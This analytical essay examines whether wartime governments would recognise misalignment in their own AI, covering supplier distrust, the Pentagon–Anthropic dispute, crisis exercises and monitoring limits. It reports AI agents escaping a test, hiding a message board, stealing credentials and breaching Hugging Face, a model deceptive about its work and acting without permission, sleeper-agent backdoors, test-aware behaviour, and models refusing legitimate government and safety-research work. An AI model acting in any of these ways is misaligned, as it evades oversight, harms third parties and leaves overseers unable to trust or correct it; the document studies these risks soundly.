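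In an invented example, an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, soldiers approve 56 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. With honest explanations, which expose the weak cases, they approve 72 right ones and 4 wrong ones. With misleading explanations, which make every case look strong, they approve 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Total approvals rise from 70 to 76 with honest explanations and to 90 with misleading ones, so an army that judged explanations by how much they increased trust would choose the misleading ones.

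Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the best way to reduce automation bias is to make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For a targeting system, independent verification could mean giving a second analyst the original photographs and intercepts before they see the AI's recommendation. The AI must not choose these files, because it could leave out the fourth call.

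## Suspicion of foreign and domestic technology suppliers

Soldiers who distrust a machine usually worry that it will be wrong, while governments more often worry about who made it. The United States and China have restricted each other's technology for years because each fears what a hostile government could do with it. In 2026 the Pentagon applied similar reasoning to an American company, Anthropic, whose AI it was using in a war.

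### Huawei, Kaspersky and DeepSeek

Britain allowed its telephone networks to use equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, but had a special centre inspect it. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious faults in how Huawei wrote its software, though Britain's cyber security agency did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. The inspectors also could not confirm that British networks were running the code they had read. In 2020, after American sanctions had disrupted Huawei's supply of chips, Britain ordered the company out of its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The fear that Huawei would spy came from China's power over the company, not from the software faults.

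The Russian company Kaspersky makes antivirus software, which has to read a computer's files to protect it. In 2017 the company acknowledged that its software had copied secret American hacking tools from a home computer in 2014, and said it had deleted them. American newspapers reported that Russian spies had used the software to search for such files. Kaspersky denied helping them. The US government ordered its agencies to remove the software in 2017 and banned new sales in 2024. Officials argued that Moscow could exploit the company's access whether or not the company cooperated.

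The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful AI model called R1 in January 2025. Australia, Taiwan and several American states and agencies soon banned its products from official devices. The security company Wiz had found a DeepSeek database containing users' chats open to the internet, which was some evidence of carelessness. But the bans were mostly about where users' data went and who could demand it.

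American officials also worried about hidden behaviour in the models themselves. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular date or phrase. In July 2025 the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in rivals' AI. In its evaluation of DeepSeek, published that September, CAISI found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

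These are serious weaknesses, but anyone can exploit them, including China's enemies. They are not evidence that DeepSeek built a backdoor.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found something closer to a hidden behaviour in R1. The model normally wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time, but this rose to 27% when the researchers mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a politically sensitive region for China. CrowdStrike thought it more likely that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had accidentally caused the behaviour than that it was sabotage.

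If CrowdStrike is right, people looking for an enemy's backdoor found an unintended fault. They needed no special access to the model. About 400 programs of each kind would give testers an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%. But the testers had to think of mentioning Tibet, which they did because they were suspicious of China. It is harder to guess which words might change the behaviour of a model made by one's own side.

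### Chinese suspicion of American products

Chinese officials reason similarly about American products. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The officials noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. They also claimed American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the Chinese government published no evidence of any.

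Beijing later reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money. In January 2026 it reportedly told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms because it feared the software could send confidential information abroad. The United States made a similar argument against Kaspersky.

Chinese officials can also point to cases of American tampering through suppliers. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, and rigged many of them so the agencies could read the messages. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed American intelligence staff opening parcels of network equipment bound for foreign buyers and inserting surveillance devices. These cases make China's suspicion reasonable, though they don't show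 that the H20 has a backdoor.

The Chinese and American governments also have commercial reasons to exclude foreign products. China wants its own chip industry, and American AI companies gain when customers avoid DeepSeek. An official can fear a backdoor and also welcome the sales that a ban brings to domestic firms, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the alarm is about security.

A government can sensibly exclude a supplier without proof of sabotage, because a well-made backdoor is hard to find and might do enormous harm in a war. But if officials judge a supplier dangerous mainly because a rival has power over it, they have little reason to examine AI made at home.

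### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon looked for an adversary even in its dispute with Anthropic, a domestic supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

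Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be.

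Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on them. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later, and the war with Iran began the following day.

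Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment on March 2, after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael ran research and engineering and was also negotiating the contract. He was judging a dispute he was part of, much as the Bureau of Ordnance had judged its own torpedo.

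In his four-page memorandum, Michael warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He argued that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms and criticised the Pentagon in the press. He also objected that someone at the company had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

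### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". The war therefore made them less willing to intervene before fully examining Hegseth's reasons.

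The two courts then reached opposite results.

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The designation is unlawful | The designation stands, by 2 votes to 1 |

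Lin found no reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. She thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fear of sabotage. It had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, several agencies were discussing or using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier in the ordinary way.

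The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applied a broader law, passed in 2018, and said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower one. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

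On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the court to agree, but it had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20. For now, one designation is void and the other remains in force.

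### The case against a supplier that shapes its model

Michael at first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic replied that it couldn't, and that once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the company can't reach it, change it or see what users ask it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped pressing the point.

It then made a better argument, about future versions. Anthropic trains restrictions and values into Claude, and the Pentagon will want newer models because, as the majority of the D.C. Circuit put it, it can't use AI that remains "trapped in amber". Anthropic could therefore train a new model to refuse a military task without touching a system already in the field. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic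 does it".

Some evidence suggested that restrictions trained into a model could interfere with government work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. The two military restrictions in dispute, by contrast, existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

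Anthropic also pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before they approve it. These tests are a reasonable safeguard against obvious refusals, but a weaker one against a model designed to pass them. The government was right that a supplier could hide something in a new version, but that argument applies to every company that trains an AI model, including those that replaced Anthropic.

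The government said it no longer trusted Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told the appeals court in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer, who supported the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander does need to know what a system will refuse to do. But Anthropic had stated its two limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a saboteur would not normally do.

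### Claude in the war with Iran

American forces very probably kept using Claude after Trump's order. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command, which ran the campaign against Iran, used Claude in the attack that began within hours of the ban. In early March The Washington Post reported that the Maven system was using Claude to help suggest and rank targets. Both newspapers relied partly on unnamed sources. The military itself confirmed using "advanced AI tools", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, but that phrase could describe several companies' products.

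Other evidence supports the newspapers' reports. Trump and Hegseth had both allowed six months for the change, and on March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael said in September that the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier, so Claude probably did not remain in Maven for the whole period.

The Pentagon was therefore relying on a system in combat while describing its maker as an unacceptable threat. If Michael expected Anthropic to interfere during an operation, the first week of a war was the most dangerous time to keep Claude running. He may not have believed the threat was serious, which would fit Lin's view that the stated reasons were a pretext. Or he may have believed it but thought that removing Claude at once would do even more harm, in which case F in the threshold rule would have been large.

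The decision to keep Claude shows that a wartime government may go on using an AI it publicly calls dangerous. A war cabinet that believed its testers' report might do the same, at least until it had a replacement. We can't tell from the decision which explanation is right.

### Trump's June memorandum

On June 5, 2026, while both cases were under way, Trump signed a directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" could block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The directive also bars anyone from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can enforce this "through contractual clauses or other means".

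As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

Trump also required AI systems to be steerable and controllable. He defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. He gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and called for a test range for national security uses.

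In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief responsible AI officer, describes this as a way to manage dependence on companies whose technology the government can't replicate. Under the Biden administration, a civilian standards body tested advanced models on a voluntary basis. Trump moved the testing into the national security agencies. Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides which uses are acceptable.

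### Who suspected the AI itself?

Hardly anyone in the Anthropic dispute asked whether Claude had aims of its own. Two judges came closest, at the appeals hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. If the danger lies in using an AI that nobody fully understands, replacing Claude with another such AI does not remove it.

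A model that refuses a task because its maker trained it to is not misaligned in the sense used here, even if the user objects. The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over whose intentions Claude should follow. A misaligned system would follow neither side's intentions, and both could lose control of it while they argued.

Anthropic had warned the Pentagon about its own AI. Amodei said that Claude was too unreliable for one kind of war, though he did not say that it was misaligned. Michael later described the company's insistence on its terms as a source of risk. He may have discounted the warning because it came from Anthropic, an example of reactive devaluation. But Anthropic had made the warning hard to judge on its technical merits, because it combined the warning with a demand for contractual limits and objected to mass surveillance largely on civil liberties grounds.

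Hegseth remarked that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, but a supplier may be silent either because its model is sound or because it has seen what happened to Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told Judge Lin's court that the government's actions could discourage open discussion among the people who best understand the technology.

A government that punishes suppliers for warnings would learn very little from not receiving any. Suppose there is a 0.20 probability that a supplier's model has a serious fault, and that suppliers of sound models never report one. If suppliers with faulty models report the fault 60% of the time, the absence of a report lowers the probability of a fault to about 0.09. If fear of losing contracts cuts the reporting rate to 10%, the absence of a report lowers the probability only to about 0.18.

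### Would the new tests find a misaligned model?

Some checks on suppliers cannot detect misalignment. Investigators can establish who owns a company, who can send updates to its software and whether a system is secretly connected to the internet, but these findings don't reveal an aim that a model picked up in training.

Tests of behaviour could reveal that a system pursues objectives its testers didn't give it, whatever the cause. Testers can't establish that a system is steerable, as Trump defines the term, without looking for such objectives, so they would be testing for misalignment even if they didn't use the word. But they could miss misalignment with other causes if the standard methods concentrate on sabotage, the danger officials described in court, instead of following his definition.

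The Pentagon's existing tests may miss faults that a new Claude model shares with an older one. According to Lin's order, evaluators give each new model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. This should reveal a sudden change, but if the baseline comes from an older model with the same fault, the fault will look normal. A tester worried about a hostile update would naturally look for differences between versions, but one worried about misalignment would also have to question what the versions share.

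Hidden behaviour can also survive careful training and testing. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and testers who used only 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers knew the trigger because they had chosen it. If a model acquired a bad aim by accident, nobody would have chosen a trigger, so testers could not find one by asking what an enemy would want.

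One remedy is to run tests like CrowdStrike's Tibet test systematically on every supplier's model, American or foreign. Testers could vary details in a targeting system's files that should make no difference, such as which unit made the request or which company built the software under attack. CAISI already compares Chinese models with American ones, so the government has people who know how to start.

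### Could the rule against changes delay a repair?

The rule that suppliers may not modify a fielded system without approval protects an army from a hostile or careless update, but it could also delay a repair. If Anthropic discovered that a Claude model was misaligned, it would have to train a replacement, because it could not patch the model like ordinary software. The Pentagon would then have to test the replacement, and might keep using the old model in the meantime.

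Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how long the tests take. Let p be the probability that the old model really is misaligned, and h the harm it would do each day if it is. Let q be the probability that the replacement has a new fault that testing would catch, and H the harm from that fault. Waiting t days for tests has an expected loss of pht, while installing the replacement untested has an expected loss of qH. Testing first is better when

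pht < qH, or t < qH/(ph).

In an invented example, p is 0.5, h is 2, q is 0.02 and H is 500. Tests are worth waiting for if they take less than ten days. A month of testing would do more harm than good if the old model kept running throughout.

The government could avoid most of this loss by switching to another supplier's model during the tests. Trump's memorandum doesn't prevent a supplier from reporting a fault, and it requires agencies to be able to take corrective action, which could include turning the system off. Agencies could also agree in advance on a faster approval process for urgent safety repairs. The rule would do the most damage where an army had only one usable model and no such process.

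A supplier may also be slow to discover the fault. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring tool attaches to them. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and the Pentagon knows how Claude behaves in a war, but neither has both kinds of information. Knowledge of the Mark 14 torpedo was similarly split between the navy's submariners and the Bureau of Ordnance.

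The separation does help investigators in one way, because a fielded Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it. The Pentagon could therefore give outside testers an exact copy of the model its forces are using. Britain's inspectors could not be sure they had an exact copy of what Huawei had supplied. The testers would also need records of the model's wartime work, and the Pentagon would have to trust them enough to share the records.

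## Whether leaders in a crisis would suspect their own AI

Crisis exercises, in which researchers give officials an invented emergency and record how they argue about it, are a closer test of how leaders would react to evidence that an AI had aims of its own than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. That dispute shows little about this, because hardly anyone offered such evidence.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

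*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that the research institute RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025. Players took the roles of senior officials on the US National Security Council. In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

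In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and nobody knows why.

Smith and colleagues don't rank the players' suspects, but they head the first issue the players argued about "Was There Any PRC [People's Republic of China] Involvement?" That suggests China was the leading suspect, though players also considered terrorists and a rogue AI. The players knew the exercise was about advanced AI, and the option of shutting systems down to contain AI agents had come up in the first turn. A real cabinet without those hints might think of AI later, or not at all.

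The players wanted to respond very differently depending on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

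Blaming China in the first turn and acting on it would have made the second turn much harder for the players, because a government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week. They therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over.

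Above all, the players lacked a quick way to find out who was behind an AI attack and whether it was deliberate. They noted that most AI experts work for private companies. They also wanted ways to shut down particular systems rather than everything, communications that an AI couldn't compromise, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. In the second turn they wanted to know what the AI was trying to achieve, but it did not communicate with them.

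Once the organisers told the players that an AI was responsible, all four groups wanted to work with China. This is some evidence against the idea that leaders fixate on an enemy, but the players didn't have to work out who was responsible, which is the hardest part of the problem. In a real crisis, leaders might hear that an AI was responsible only from a disputed report, and a Chinese attack might explain the evidence about as well.

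The players also had no reason to protect the AI. Nobody told them that it was American, and their own forces did not rely on it, so they gave up little by fighting it, which means F was small in the threshold rule. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the fourth run. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

### Exercises about a rival's AI and a national champion

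Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots. Players first hear that China, a rival, plans to spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly an AI that can match people at any intellectual task. In the second turn, an American company says it has already built AGI and asks for government support.

Players who thought falling behind China was a bigger danger than AI's threat to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. All of them faced the same rival, so rivalry alone did not determine what they recommended. But because every run of the game included the Chinese programme, we can't tell whether hearing about it made anyone less concerned about safety.

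The players wanted to check the American company's technical claims as well as China's timetable, which supports the view that danger sharpens judgement. But they were questioning how capable the AI was, and a cabinet could confirm that an AI was extremely capable without learning whether it would do what its users wanted.

European officials played a game in which they had more reason to protect the AI, because their own government had funded and publicly backed it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using the AI, an invented model called FlowGPT, to carry out cyberattacks.

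Ministers could not act against FlowGPT's developer without admitting their own failure and accepting damage to a company they had treated as a strategic asset. They also had no trustworthy way to test the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. A war cabinet with a misaligned AI would probably face both problems. But these officials were not at war, and FlowGPT was not misaligned, since the criminals were using it for their own purposes.

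*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a first-hand account of playing a rogue AI in a game based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which companies build superhuman AI by the end of that year. In some games of this kind, the person playing the AI draws its goals at random, and the other players don't know whether the AI is on their side. An organiser who ran such a game many times could count how often leaders distrusted an aligned AI as well as how often they trusted a misaligned one, which the RAND exercises can't show.

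More evidence may come from RAND. Girven writes that its team has run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, and that Two Moonshots was the first scenario the team reported on.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI failed to recognise its own AI as the intruder in a real break-in. The intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, on July 11. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the platform announced the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said that its own models had done it. They had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, and had searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers.

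OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In May, an AI agent stuck on a test found it could leave files in a shared software store and wrote a note there for other agents. Soon they were exchanging tips about security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Later that month, an internal team saw one agent using this message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

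In early July the agents overloaded the store and it crashed. OpenAI investigated, cleared the message board, repaired the flaw and resumed training. Two days later the agents rebuilt the board by another method. The investigators had correctly identified the culprits but treated the problem as a flaw to repair, although the agents still had a reason to look for another one.

OpenAI found out about its part in the break-in almost by accident. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's investigation had found exposed. According to the programmer Willison (2026), OpenAI then learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

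Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and shown no interest in anything a thief could sell, according to Tom's Hardware. That choice of files suggested the intruder wasn't an ordinary criminal, but it was the credentials that showed whose AI it was.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work for safety reasons, Fortune (2026) reports. It then used a model from Z.ai, a Chinese company. In a war with China, an American investigator might not be allowed to use a Chinese model, or might not trust its answer.

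OpenAI was slow to suspect its own models even though it had no enemy to blame, so organisations can make this mistake without the pressure of war. An enemy would probably make the mistake more likely, because investigators would have another plausible suspect. But a wartime government would also have had reasons to investigate the intrusion quickly, and might have stopped the test on June 27 for fear of a foreign attack. We can't tell from this case which effect would be stronger.

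### Sabotage in a wartime supply system

Suppose an army uses an AI to send fuel and ammunition to the front. In the third week of a war, several shipments go to the wrong bases, and a brigade runs out of shells during an attack. Investigators consider four explanations.

| Explanation | What investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Enemy hacking | Unusual logins or outside connections, and losses timed to help the enemy's operations |
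| An insider | Changes under one person's account, which stop when that person loses access |
| Ordinary error | A bad map, a wrong code or a software bug, with no attempt to hide the mistake |
| Misalignment | Orders from the AI itself that serve some aim its users didn't give it, and that an untouched copy might repeat |

Investigators could misread some of these signs. At OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Another model created a new administrator login with a key that earlier agents had left behind. If the supply AI did the same, investigators might find a stolen password and reasonably suspect a hacker or a disloyal officer.

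The following invented example shows how a series of findings might change the army's estimates. Before investigating, the army puts the probability of ordinary error at 60%, hacking at 25%, an insider at 10% and misalignment at 5%. After each finding, each explanation's probability is multiplied by the chance of that finding if the explanation is true, then divided by the total of all four results. Each cell in the table gives the chance of the finding, followed by the updated probability. The calculation assumes that, for any one explanation, the findings are independent.

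| Finding | Error | Hacking | Insider | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping records were altered to hide the diversions | 0.01 → 3% | 0.50 → 61% | 0.50 → 24% | 0.50 → 12% |
| A search finds no intruder or disloyal employee | 0.90 → 8% | 0.20 → 37% | 0.30 → 22% | 0.90 → 33% |
| An untouched copy of the AI makes the same diversions offline | 0.50 → 15% | 0.05 → 7% | 0.05 → 4% | 0.60 → 74% |

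The altered records nearly rule out an honest mistake, but they fit the other three explanations equally well. Hacking is now the most likely explanation only because it was more likely than the other two to begin with. An army that stopped investigating at this point would have good reason to blame the enemy, and would be right roughly 60% of the time. The third test is the best at exposing the AI, because a hacker's changes to the working system would not affect a copy that the army had stored before the war.

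The copy might behave well because it recognised the test, so if it made no diversions, the probability of misalignment would fall only to 18%. The probability of hacking would be 48%. In the earlier example of a war in which withdrawing the AI would be harmful, the threshold for withdrawing it was 30%, so leaders should keep it. Where sabotage would do more harm than withdrawal, the threshold was 5%, so they should withdraw it.

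If the investigators never think of misalignment, they in effect give it a probability of zero, which no finding can raise. After the same three findings, including the copy's diversions, they would put ordinary error at 57%, hacking at 27% and an insider at 16%. They would look for a bug and keep using a misaligned AI. The German inquiries into Enigma failed in a similar way, because the investigators could always find another explanation for their losses.

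A repeated diversion would mean the model is unsafe, but it wouldn't show whether the fault arose by accident or because an enemy had tampered with the AI's training before the army stored its copy.

The army can take some steps before it knows which explanation is right, as the RAND players suggested for a cyberattack. It can have people plan the most urgent shipments, keep a second set of records where the AI can't change them, and preserve an exact copy of the model. These steps make sense under all four explanations and require much less evidence than dropping the AI.

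### How clear a warning would be

Even complete records might not settle whether an AI is misaligned. OpenAI said its models attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to complete their tests, and Fortune notes that they may not have considered this cheating. OpenAI had asked them to exploit software flaws, so one could blame the attack on a badly secured test. But nobody had asked them to steal the answers from another company, and getting the answers by any means looks like an aim OpenAI did not intend. The case therefore fits the narrow definition of misalignment fairly well, even if the models were not trying to harm anyone.

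OpenAI also found a likely contributing cause in its training. According to Axios, agents in one training run learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools didn't work, and some received rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke in, copied the original and received credit for success. A supply AI that had learned to do this might alter delivery records when it couldn't make a delivery, simply because its training had rewarded records that looked right.

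Other warnings come from less dramatic tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but frequent refusals to do the work. A refusal might show misplaced caution or an unwanted aim, but it is at least visible, whereas a saboteur would pretend to help.

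If an AI suspects a test more often during tests than during real work, its test results are less reliable, and the wider the gap, the less reliable they are. Suppose a misaligned AI behaves badly only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one in 95% of tests but only 20% of real tasks. It would misbehave in 5% of tests and 80% of real tasks, so its real rate of misbehavior would be 16 times the rate found in testing. If it suspected a test equally often in both, the test results would be accurate.

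Monitoring real work avoids part of this problem. Developers typically have one AI agent review another's actions and written plans. But in December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. An AI whose written plans left out its real aim could get past a monitor that relied on them.

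Monitors also make mistakes. The AI Security Institute used one to look for cheating and calls its count a lower bound because the monitor may have missed some cases. In one test that the institute had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. The institute traced what looked like an outside attack to a model it was testing, much as the supply investigators would have to do.

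The institute has also stopped work because of its own AI. In August 2026 it reported that agents in a hacking test had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its most dangerous tests, added live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and had resumed most of its work by October 1, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*. This shows that a government body can heed a clear warning about AI it is running. But nobody was relying on those tests to win a battle, and even so, the pause was temporary.

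### OpenAI's decisions under commercial rivalry

OpenAI handled two warnings differently within three months. In June its staff let a test continue after the alert about the agents' message board, but in September the company scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff 2026, Wall Street Journal) explains what was wrong with the model.

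GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing hard tasks without help, so the company gave up something valuable. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In an army's supply system, such deception could produce false delivery records, and acting without permission could send trucks somewhere nobody had approved.

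OpenAI had strong competitors in both months, so competition alone can't explain why it acted in September but not in June. The main difference was probably the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reported that, according to an employee speaking at a conference, the company was "consciously slowing down research" by August to improve security. Alabama's attorney general had also sent it a subpoena. After a public disaster, releasing another unreliable model would have harmed OpenAI more than before, which raised M. The warning was also clearer, because testers could compare the new model directly with its predecessor.

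Kennedy's government similarly became more careful once it had photographs of the Soviet missiles. If wartime leaders also need an undeniable incident before they act, they may heed warnings about their AI only after it has done serious damage. The Astra decision is a little more hopeful, since OpenAI stopped the model before it harmed any customers.

OpenAI faced competition for customers rather than a physical threat, and it had other models to sell. Its decisions are therefore better evidence about leaders who have time and a fallback than about a cabinet under attack.

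### Rivalry in experiments and polls

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han studied competitive pressure more directly, using a game in which pairs of people raced to develop an imaginary AI. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step, or unsafe development and move one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

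The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 players. In one of their fuller analyses, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round by about 1.8. That would raise a 40% chance to about 55%.

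Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was less certain, because it was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Both patterns came from exploratory work, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. Being behind may have made players accept more risk, but they already knew the risks from the rules, so the game can't show whether it would also make them disbelieve a tester.

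*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 survey experiment by the research group GovAI, tested messages about China on the American public. One group read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead. Two others read that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, one with a quotation from Elon Musk and the other with one from Stephen Hawking. A comparison group read no article. Everyone then said whether they supported more military AI and whether they supported cooperation with China on safety, even at some loss of American advantage.

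The message about staying ahead made little difference. The Musk version of the war message reduced agreement with more military AI by 27%, but the Hawking version had no clear effect. Opinions on the two policies were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so people did not generally see a race and cooperation as opposites.

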